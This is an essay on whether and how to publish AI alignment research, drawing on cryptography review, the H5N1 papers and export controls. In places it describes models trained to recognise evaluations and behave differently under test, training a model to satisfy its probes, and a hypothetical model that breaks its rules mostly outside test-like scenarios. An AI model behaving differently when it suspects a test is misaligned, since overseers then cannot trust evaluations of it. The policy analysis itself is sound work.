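Theory is the easiest to publish, but a project that published only its theory would publish very little, because there is not much of it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of AI safety, fell from 17.6% of the field's papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Over the same period, work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%.

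Training methods can increase the risk of harm even when they don't make models more capable, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this kind of reason. It proposes looking for alignment methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving users such fine control. Developers can also train a model to weigh the request itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards helpfulness and safety together, so that the model gives as much help as it safely can.

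For evaluations, it helps to separate a warning from the method that produced it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, makes this distinction. If a country discovers that criminals could misuse a new AI system, it may benefit from warning other countries, because they can then protect themselves. But methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

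Flawed models are more useful to outsiders when their makers explain how they made them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 such models. Even when two models had the same fault to the same degree, how the researchers produced the training data could make it much easier or harder to detect. A tool that works on one flawed model may fail on another, so other researchers need the training recipe and preferably several models. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) shows how to withhold only part of such work. The team described its method and used public models and data, but did not release the weights it had deliberately trained to be unsafe. Someone with enough skill could recreate those weights, but would have to do the training themselves.

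Safeguards in ordinary model weights offer little protection after release, because further training can remove them fairly easily. With incident records, the problem is that outsiders see too few of them. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases rely on news articles, so they miss failures that never became public. Countries could agree on which details to report and to whom, without publishing everything.

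### The dispute over publishing

Some researchers hold that alignment results should be public by default, because errors otherwise go unnoticed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that alignment researchers often have to show that a model will not do something, such as deceive its users. One team's failure to find the behaviour is weak evidence that it never occurs. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing any such check is still only 27.8%.

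Wang and colleagues found an error of the kind that openness can expose. R-Judge's records and scoring rule are public, so they could work out what a useless model would score. The test uses a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

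A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The other argument for openness is that every developer needs the methods. The Singapore Consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but work together on aviation safety. If one company learned how to stop models from deceiving people and kept the method secret, its rivals' models would still deceive people.

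The best reply is that publication doesn't guarantee that errors will be found and isn't always needed to find them. Anyone could criticize Navaie's ten papers, yet none could cite an independent check. Peierls found the flaw in Thomson's secret fusion reactor because Thomson had sent him the design. A company can also share a safety method privately with other developers. Private criticism has limits, though, as Thomson's later designs showed.

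Those who want to withhold some results argue that safety and capability are too closely connected to separate. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety "almost always" bring powerful AI closer. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that a deeper understanding of a model helps people improve it about as much as it helps them align it. Researchers may not learn which insights did harm until years after publishing them.

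Computer security researchers have long published weaknesses so that people can fix them, but *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* warns against assuming that this works for AI. Publication is more likely to help defenders if an adequate defence exists and if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway. A software company can often fix a flaw with an update, but an AI developer can't update a copy of a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

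One answer to the first of these arguments is that if nobody can tell harmful insights from harmless ones, secrecy has to cover almost everything, and safety research loses most of its critics. Another is that the effect on capability may be small. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warned against making AI better at the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs, because the same skills could speed up AI development in general. A reply argued that AI companies already work so hard on general ability that outsiders add little, and that the bigger worry was abilities companies are not trying to build, such as finding flaws in the systems that keep an AI under control.

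Most alignment researchers seem to find some side effects acceptable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70% disagreed that work should be avoided if it might also advance capabilities. They are not neutral, since the restriction would apply to their own work.

The case for withholding is much stronger for items that could enable a specific misuse than for those that could make AI more capable in general. A large AI company will probably find a general improvement sooner or later, but few would-be attackers could write a good set of questions about weapons, or answer them. It therefore makes sense to publish by default and to require anyone who wants to withhold an item to explain what harm publishing it would do.

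Navaie's proposal works much the same way. Researchers can publish a result in full, publish it with parts removed, share it only with vetted outsiders, or delay it until the danger has passed. Even when they delay a result, they say at once that it exists and why they are withholding it. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing processes secret but publish how they ran their trials and what side effects they found.

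### When tests leak into training data

Publishing a test can spoil it even if the questions are harmless. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the published test and its answers. A model that has seen the answers gets an inflated score. The Singapore Consensus recommends keeping test material secure and maintaining it over time, so that tests are harder for developers to game.

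Leakage does more damage to a test for evaluation awareness. A model trained on the scenarios might recognise them from memory, and researchers could mistake this for an ability to recognise tests in general. Even a description of a test might have an effect. Donnelly and colleagues used 164,470 invented documents and further training to teach a model to mark suspected tests, so a single paper would presumably do far less. But *Alignment Pretraining* found that text about AI in a model's training data affects how well aligned the model becomes, and many papers now describe models that deceive people.

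Researchers have several partial remedies. They can put a unique string of characters in every test file, so that developers who choose to look can find the files and remove them from their training data. They can publish the procedure for writing questions and write new questions for each round of testing. They can also keep part of the test secret. If a new model does much better on the published questions than on secret ones of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the published ones.

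The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a test stops distinguishing between models once many of them score near the top. Researchers then lose little by publishing its questions, and others can check whether the old results were sound.

### Sorting the example programme's outputs

The three institutes can publish their methods paper in full, because other developers need the procedure and outsiders cannot judge the programme's findings without it. A dishonest developer might use the procedure to train a model until it no longer appeared to recognise tests, much as *Features as Rewards* trained a model to satisfy its probes. The institutes can guard against such training by keeping some scenarios secret and using them to check suspicious results.

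The partners can also publish the code once they have removed passwords and anything that reveals how the company's systems work. Each institute should inspect the code before running it, because a partner could have planted a backdoor. Publishing the code also helps because outsiders may notice a backdoor that the partners missed.

The 500 scenarios are harmless if they concern ordinary office work, but they could leak into training data. The institutes could publish 100 chosen at random, so that anyone can judge their quality, and keep the other 400 for testing. The rival country's institute, or either of the allied ones, could still pass the 400 to its own AI companies. Each institute could therefore write some scenarios that the other two see only after a round of testing.

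The danger of the flawed model depends on which rules it breaks. If it refuses to help with weapons during tests but helps otherwise, the institutes should share the weights only with a few vetted researchers. But they could just as well train it to give temperatures in Celsius when it recognises a test and in Fahrenheit otherwise. The weights would then be safe to publish, and outsiders could still use the model to check whether the procedure detects the change. The institutes should publish the training recipe as well. It could help someone build a model that behaves well only in tests, but it would add little to what Donnelly and colleagues have already described about training a model to react to suspected evaluations.

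The records from the guarded model are the hardest to sort, and the company will have a say in how they are shared. Competitors could train their own models on the written reasoning, and every record quotes a scenario, so publishing them all would reveal the scenarios that aren't public. The institutes could publish the scores for all 500 scenarios and the model's answers to both versions of the 100 public ones. The written reasoning is harder to share, even inside the programme. The company may trust the two allied institutes with it but not the third, which would then have to accept conclusions it could not check.

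## Reviewing papers before publication, in cryptography and influenza research

Even when a project has sorted its outputs in advance, a paper can still contain something dangerous that nobody expected. Prepublication review gives a security body a chance to notice the danger before the paper comes out. American cryptographers accepted a voluntary form of review in the early 1980s, after a long dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA). Thirty years later a US advisory board asked two influenza teams to withhold their methods, then changed its mind.

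### The dispute over cryptography

Until the 1970s few people outside government studied codes. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) traces the wider interest that followed to American businesses, which were linking their computers and wanted to keep their data confidential. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

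According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the NSA worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already had, or learn something that helped them break American ones. The last danger would persist for decades because governments replace coding equipment slowly. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

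The dispute over cryptography research began with funding. Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that in 1975 the NSA claimed to be the only agency allowed to fund cryptography research and tried to stop grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. In 1977 the NSF agreed to show the NSA research proposals, but said it would not accept objections without reasons.

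In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group would present new work. J. A. Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn the society that publishing such papers could break several laws, including the one on arms exports, and that these "modern weapons technologies" could have "more than academic effect". Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that month, denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on personal initiative.

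According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills. That October the students stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action. Hellman had tried earlier to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not say.

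The same month, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the invention to anyone except federal agents, under penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons or end date and mentioned no right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

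In the summer of 1980, Inman objected to two NSF grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented RSA, the best-known public-key system, with Adi Shamir. Inman wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both apply to the NSA for money instead. Adleman refused because he feared the NSA would classify the work.

The NSF funded Adleman that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classification, let the NSF review it, and delay publication for up to sixty days. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, rejected the same wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, on terms that both sides accepted.

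By then the NSA had missed its best chance to intervene. It had approved an earlier funding proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewing a research plan is useful only if the plan shows what the researchers are likely to find, which they often don't know in advance.

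### What the Study Group agreed

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA wanted a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without a licence. But the Justice Department had concluded in a 1978 memorandum that the government could not constitutionally use arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing.

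The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. It had not sought security clearances for its members, and it felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if they had a choice. It settled on the following procedure, for a trial period:

1. The NSA consults the relevant technical societies and then decides which research areas to cover.
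2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submit them to a journal.
3. It returns each manuscript promptly and explains any change, deletion or delay it proposes, "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. Authors and publishers need not take part, and need not comply with any request.

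Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He objected that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that the field needed controls.

### Whether voluntary review worked

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA raised security concerns about two, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. Foley, citing a congressional hearing from March of that year, puts the number at 25 and also reports no trouble.

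The NSA still had doubts. It disliked the precedent, and it saw a danger in letting a journal and a security agency review a paper at the same time, presumably because the journal's referees might read the secret before the agency could object. It mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through, and it expected this risk to grow as more researchers entered the field.

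Later judgements of the review system differ. Pierce wrote in 1984 that it had failed, and quoted a verdict that the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that it ran for a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because cryptography had acquired so many uses. Foley thinks the NSA did better by cooperating with academics than it had by trying to censor them.

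Wallerstein's figures do not support the claim that researchers ignored the system. The group formed in 1980 and the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers sent for review by 1982 would be more than a fifth of everything published in that time. But the figures don't include papers that authors chose not to send, and authors who expected an objection had the most reason not to send theirs. There is also no way to know what harm the two flagged papers would have done.

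The NSA also had a stake in the outcome of its reviews, because its job included reading foreign messages. Good public cryptography made that job harder, and the benefits went mostly to other people. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm had been smaller than expected, because at first hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. Inman also said that if the same choice came up again, the question would be how quickly researchers could provide systems to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. Wallerstein had pointed out in 1982 that too much secrecy could damage national security by leaving businesses open to sabotage.

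Wallerstein warned that cryptography was unusual and that its solution might not suit other fields. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it used cryptography itself, and problem papers were rare.

Alignment research fails the first two conditions. It may partly meet the third, because bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute employ people who test models, but testing a model is different from knowing which published ideas would help an attacker. Nobody knows what share of alignment papers would worry a competent reviewer.

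Older attempts at voluntary censorship suggest that it also helps to tell publishers what to withhold. Pierce notes that the American press code of the First World War largely failed because publications outside the scheme printed the information anyway. A 1954 scheme to keep unclassified strategic data from foreign countries also had little effect. But compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship gave the press a narrow code listing the types of military information to leave out. Wartime patriotism must have helped, but the censors had also told editors what to look for, which the NSA would not do for Hellman.

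### The secret British discovery

British government cryptographers had found public-key methods before the Americans. James Ellis worked at CESG, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected the government's own communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone had thought a sender and a recipient obviously needed to share a secret. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the recipient of a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, even though the two callers had shared no secret. By 1970 Ellis had proved that something similar was possible, in theory, for written messages.

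Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, M, and calculates

C = the remainder on dividing M^N by N

Someone who knows P and Q can easily recover M from C. The method is secure because it is very hard to work out large primes from their product. For example, with the primes 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient uses the primes to calculate the exponents 5 and 3. Then 18^5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18^3 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either prime is 2, the original message.

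Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described in April 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to create a shared key over an open line, and wrote an internal report on it in August 1976. Diffie and Hellman published the same method that November. GCHQ did not reveal any of this until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

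Secrecy therefore kept the ideas from the public for only a few years, although GCHQ withheld its own papers for more than two decades. If the NSA had tried to suppress the American work, the delay would probably have been similar, since researchers elsewhere could have made the same discovery. A review body can seldom know how close other people are to a result, and in this case even the academics didn't know that GCHQ had already made the discovery.

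Ellis defended this secrecy. Most scientists gain by publishing first, but the value of cryptography to a government depends on how little its adversaries know, and Ellis thought a closed community could be large enough to keep its work sound. The British mathematics was sound, but it is less clear that keeping it secret helped the government much. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, did not appear until the 1980s.

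Secrecy also led to conflicting accounts of who invented the 1973 method. The NSA credits Ellis, while Ellis credits Cocks and cites an internal paper under Cocks's name.

### Classification as the means of control

Wallerstein's history was an appendix to the National Academies' 1982 report on scientific communication and national security. The Department of Defense and the NSF sponsored the study, and Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, chaired it. NSDD-189, the presidential directive of September 1985, relied on this study when it left most fundamental research unrestricted.

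The Study Group's system had covered papers that were unclassified but possibly sensitive. The directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* left almost no room for that category in federally funded fundamental research. If national security requires control over the results, the government must classify them. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. If the research is unclassified, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

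This helps researchers because they know the rules before they begin. It also makes restricting research harder for the government, which has to justify a formal designation instead of quietly pressuring an author. But it works badly for unexpected results, since officials must either classify a finished result or allow its publication. It also covers only federally funded research, while companies do much of today's work on alignment.

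*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon argued that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, left a loophole for further controls. The directive's exception for statutes is wide, because it includes export law. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later listed review clauses in research contracts, and NSA review of material for open meetings, among the causes of continuing conflict with academic cryptographers.

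The directive remains in force, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes it as under pressure, mainly because of concern about China. The pressure comes more from limits on whom researchers work with and who pays them than from new limits on what they may publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* groups the newer rules under the name "research security". Several of them apply to the kind of unclassified research the directive protects.

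The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) says that American research "remains open", but proposes to bar high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies, from receiving money for fundamental research. Researchers may therefore be unable to write a paper with a particular partner even when they are free to publish it.

### The bird flu papers

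In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill people but does not spread easily between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team, at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the other, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both teams had altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work.

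That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, recommended removing details from both papers. According to MDedge, the board feared that someone could use a full account of the methods to endanger public health. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* adds that the board worried about an accidental release of the viruses. The recommendation was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it, and *Nature* and *Science* held the papers back.

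The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. According to the NIH's statement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the board had considered clearer manuscripts, advice from more influenza experts, unpublished data on the disease and relevant security information.

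Kawaoka offered another explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, suggesting that the board now better understood the implications for public health. The team had been able to explain that one protein in viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations before the virus could spread through the air between ferrets. The paper therefore warned of a danger from existing viruses, as well as possibly showing how to make one that spreads this way.

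The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Medical Xpress' *U.S. gives green light to publish controversial bird flu research* (2012) reported the official view that the findings were beneficial and posed little risk to national security. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

As in cryptography, the influenza reviewers could not forbid publication, and the authors eventually published. But they had more influence than the cryptography reviewers, because the journals and the agency that funded the research followed their advice. The influenza reviewers also had less to lose from publication than the NSA, whose own work suffered when cryptographers published.

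The reversal shows why authors need a chance to respond. If the board had stopped after its first meeting, other scientists would not have had the methods and could not have tested the results properly. The first decision may still have been reasonable, because in March the board was judging different manuscripts and had more information. Even then, six of the 18 members who voted opposed publishing Fouchier's paper as proposed, so a panel with a few different members might have decided the other way.

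Review also came too late to address one of the board's two fears, an accident with the viruses. Deleting a paragraph might discourage other laboratories from making them, but the two teams had already made theirs. On the first day of the March meeting, the US government issued a policy for overseeing such research at the project stage.

### How many reviewers alignment research would need

The following illustrative calculation applies the 1982 procedure to alignment research, using the rate at which the NSA flagged papers. Every other number is an assumption, including the number of alignment papers a year, which depends heavily on what counts as alignment.

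Suppose a reviewer spends 4 hours on the first reading of each paper. A flagged paper takes another 40 hours, for a second opinion and for discussions with the authors. One reviewer can do 1,600 hours of this work in a year. Then

reviewers needed = papers per year × (4 + share flagged × 40) / 1,600

The NSA flagged 2 papers in 46, or about 4.3%, so the average paper takes 5.74 hours.

| Papers per year | Flagged papers | Full-time reviewers |
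|---|---|---|
| 100 (the upper limit for cryptography in 1982) | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 217 | 18 |
| 20,000 | 870 | 72 |

One official working part-time could have reviewed all American cryptography papers. Alignment research, at 5,000 papers a year, would need a small office. The share of papers flagged is very uncertain because the estimate rests on two cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 15%, so 5,000 papers would need 13 to 31 reviewers. The true rate in alignment research could also lie outside that interval, because the NSA was looking for different dangers.

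Most governments could afford 18 reviewers, though they might struggle to hire people who understand both AI models and the ways criminals or foreign states might use them. Deadlines would be a bigger problem, because machine learning researchers submit many of their papers to a few large conferences. If 2,000 of the 5,000 papers arrived in one week, 18 reviewers would need nearly five months to review them, far longer than the sixty-day limit in Adleman's grant. Meeting that limit would take about 44 reviewers, many of whom would have little to do for the rest of the year.

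The first readings take up about 70% of the time, so the best way to save work is to review fewer papers. Suppose authors had a short, specific list of dangerous content, like the American censors' code in the Second World War, and used it to pick out a tenth of the papers. If that tenth included every paper a reviewer would flag, seven reviewers could do the work instead of 18. The list might include methods for extracting weapons knowledge from a model or removing its safeguards. Authors using it would still miss a very dangerous result of a kind nobody had thought to list.

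### Review in the example programme

The three institutes will be able to handle the number of papers to review. If they write five papers a year and a reviewer flags one, the work comes to 60 hours. They will have difficulty following the 1982 procedure because it relied on one agency in one country, and they answer to three governments.

If three governments each review every paper and independently flag 4.3% of them, the chance that at least one objects to a given paper is 1 − (44/46)³, or 12.5%, almost three times the rate for a single reviewer. If every objection were binding, the most cautious government would set the rules for all three, and any of them could block a paper for political reasons.

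Review could also reveal a secret, because the rival country's security agency would read every draft sent to it. Each institute should therefore check its own material at home before sharing it with its partners. A joint panel can then review the finished paper, which contains only what all three institutes have already seen.

The panel could have five members, following the Study Group's model. Each institute would appoint one, and the three would together choose two outside scientists, so that no government held a majority. Authors would submit a paper to the panel and a journal at the same time, and the panel would have 30 days to object in writing. If it missed the deadline, they could publish. Authors could also reject the panel's advice, as in 1982, but would have to say so publicly and include as much of the panel's reasoning as was safe to print. If review were binding, the work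 might lose the American exemption from export control for fundamental research, if that exemption applied to any of it.

The panel should see the plan for the deliberately flawed model before anyone trains it, because the weights will already exist by the time there is a paper to review. If the planned fault were dangerous, the panel could ask for a harmless one instead, such as the switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The plan would have to state the fault precisely, or the panel could miss the danger, as the NSA missed RSA.

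The company that owns the guarded model will also want to read papers before publication, to protect its trade secrets. It should do this separately from the security review and have to state which passages it wants removed and why. Otherwise it could describe an embarrassing result as a security risk. Suppose the programme finds that the model breaks its rules in 30% of the scenarios that resemble ordinary work and 2% of those that resemble tests. The company may have good reason to remove an extract that reveals its private instructions to the model, but the two percentages should stay in the paper.

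## Working under export control, from encryption software to AI models

The reviewers in cryptography and influenza could only advise, but export control is law, and researchers who deliberately break it can go to prison. It also covers conversations between colleagues, so it can apply long before anyone writes a paper.

### How export control reaches research

The United States has two main lists of export-controlled items. The State Department's Munitions List covers military goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The controls also cover software and technical data, which is the information needed to develop, make or use a listed item.

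The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes how officials used the rules on technical data to restrict talks at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners in the audience might take the information home. The same concern is behind the rule that telling a foreigner about controlled technology counts as an export even within the United States, though this does not apply to permanent residents.

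Two exclusions exempt most academic work from the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. One covers published information, which anyone can obtain and pass on, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. It also covers a manuscript that authors send to foreign co-authors or journal editors, intending to make it public.

The other exclusion, for the results of fundamental research, stops applying if researchers accept limits on publication for security or commercial reasons. A sponsor may still check a paper for patentable inventions, or for confidential information it supplied, as long as any delay is temporary. If the sponsor can delete any material it chooses, the exclusion does not apply until that restriction is lifted.

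The exclusion covers the results of research, but not all the material used to produce them. If a company lends a team export-controlled source code, the team may need a licence to show that code to a foreign member, even if the team plans to publish all its findings.

If a team loses both exclusions, its material becomes subject to the regulations, and the team has to check whether the list covers it. Unlisted material can go to most countries without a licence, but sending it to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations or certain military users requires one.

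### Encryption on the Munitions List

Until 1996 most encryption software was on the Munitions List. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) says officials wanted the controls both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let them use licence applications to learn about new products and influence their design. Senior intelligence officials accepted that reading foreign messages would become harder in the long run, so they mainly wanted to delay this.

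From 1992, a company could get its mass-market software off the Munitions List and export it under the Commerce Department's easier rules by weakening the encryption to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The State Department checked each product by sending the company test data and a key, then comparing the company's encrypted result with the correct one.

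The State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on a licence for software on the Munitions List, and no court could review its decision, while the Commerce Department had 120 days and its decisions were subject to judicial review. When a program moved to the Commerce Department, the transfer usually covered only its object code, the form that a computer runs. The source code, which people can read and change, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

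In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their e-mail. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. The US government did not treat books as munitions, even when they contained code. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could leave the country freely, but it refused to allow the same for a disk containing the book's code. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version of PGP and turned it back into a working program, without breaking American law.

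### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it with a paper explaining the idea. The department replied that he would need a licence as an arms exporter. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rules violated his freedom of speech.

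A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before speech takes place. The court found the rule unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards such as prompt court review. It stressed that its decision was narrow and did not make all software protected speech.

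The decision never became a binding precedent. The court withdrew it that September to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. But in April 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the Constitution's protection of speech covers source code.

By then the policy had begun to change. In its 1996 report, the National Research Council's committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, and making 56-bit products easy to export. The 13 of its 16 members who had security clearances concluded that the public could debate the policy without seeing classified information.

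At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. The new rules confirmed the exception for source code printed in books but still controlled the same code in electronic form.

In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its remaining export controls on encryption. After a technical review, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country. Anyone could post encryption source code online, as long as they told the government where to find it.

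### What the controls achieved and what they cost

How much the controls helped is hard to judge because intelligence agencies keep their successes secret, but the agencies had a reasonable case. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so restricting large companies affected far more messages than a free program for enthusiasts could. Netscape, for example, offered foreign customers a browser with 40-bit keys, while Americans could get one with 128-bit keys. Even after PGP had spread around the world, the agencies could hope to read much of the traffic for several more years.

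Export controls left foreign customers with weak protection. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez used about 120 computers to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. American companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could offer stronger encryption.

The weak encryption methods stayed in use after the export rules ended. To qualify for easy export, products had to limit some public keys to 512 bits. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted such keys and attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

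The controls therefore mostly affected companies with products to sell and lawyers to consult, and had little effect on ideas and code that one person could print or post. In alignment research, a company's secret model weights are like those commercial products, and methods papers are like Snuffle.

### A standard that outsiders attacked, and one they had to trust

Secrecy around DES, the old American encryption standard, made people suspicious of it. The National Bureau of Standards proposed DES in 1975, based on an IBM design that the NSA had helped to change. The key had been cut from 128 bits to 56, and critics also feared a hidden weakness. The National Research Council explains that the shorter key did weaken DES considerably, but that other changes the NSA suggested appear to have protected it against a form of attack that few outsiders knew about.

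The bureau, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose the successor to DES in the open. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to submit designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and it accepted 15 candidates from 12 countries. Every team had to publish its design and had good reason to attack the others' designs. During the first conference, in 1998, six cryptographers from several countries wrote up an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry.

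Five designs reached the final round of the AES competition, including one from Rivest and colleagues, one from Schneier and colleagues, and one from a British, Israeli and Norwegian team. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Three years later the NSA approved AES for protecting top-secret information. The American government trusted a foreign design with its secrets because it could study it and read other people's attempts to break it.

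NIST was less open about Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it standardised in 2006. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number s means adding s copies of it. This is easy to do, but working out s from the original point and the result is practically impossible.

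The generator keeps a secret number, s, and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates sQ and outputs most of the first coordinate of that point.
2. It calculates sP, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the new s.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees one output and tries the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, one of which gives sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

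d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so the person can predict everything that follows.

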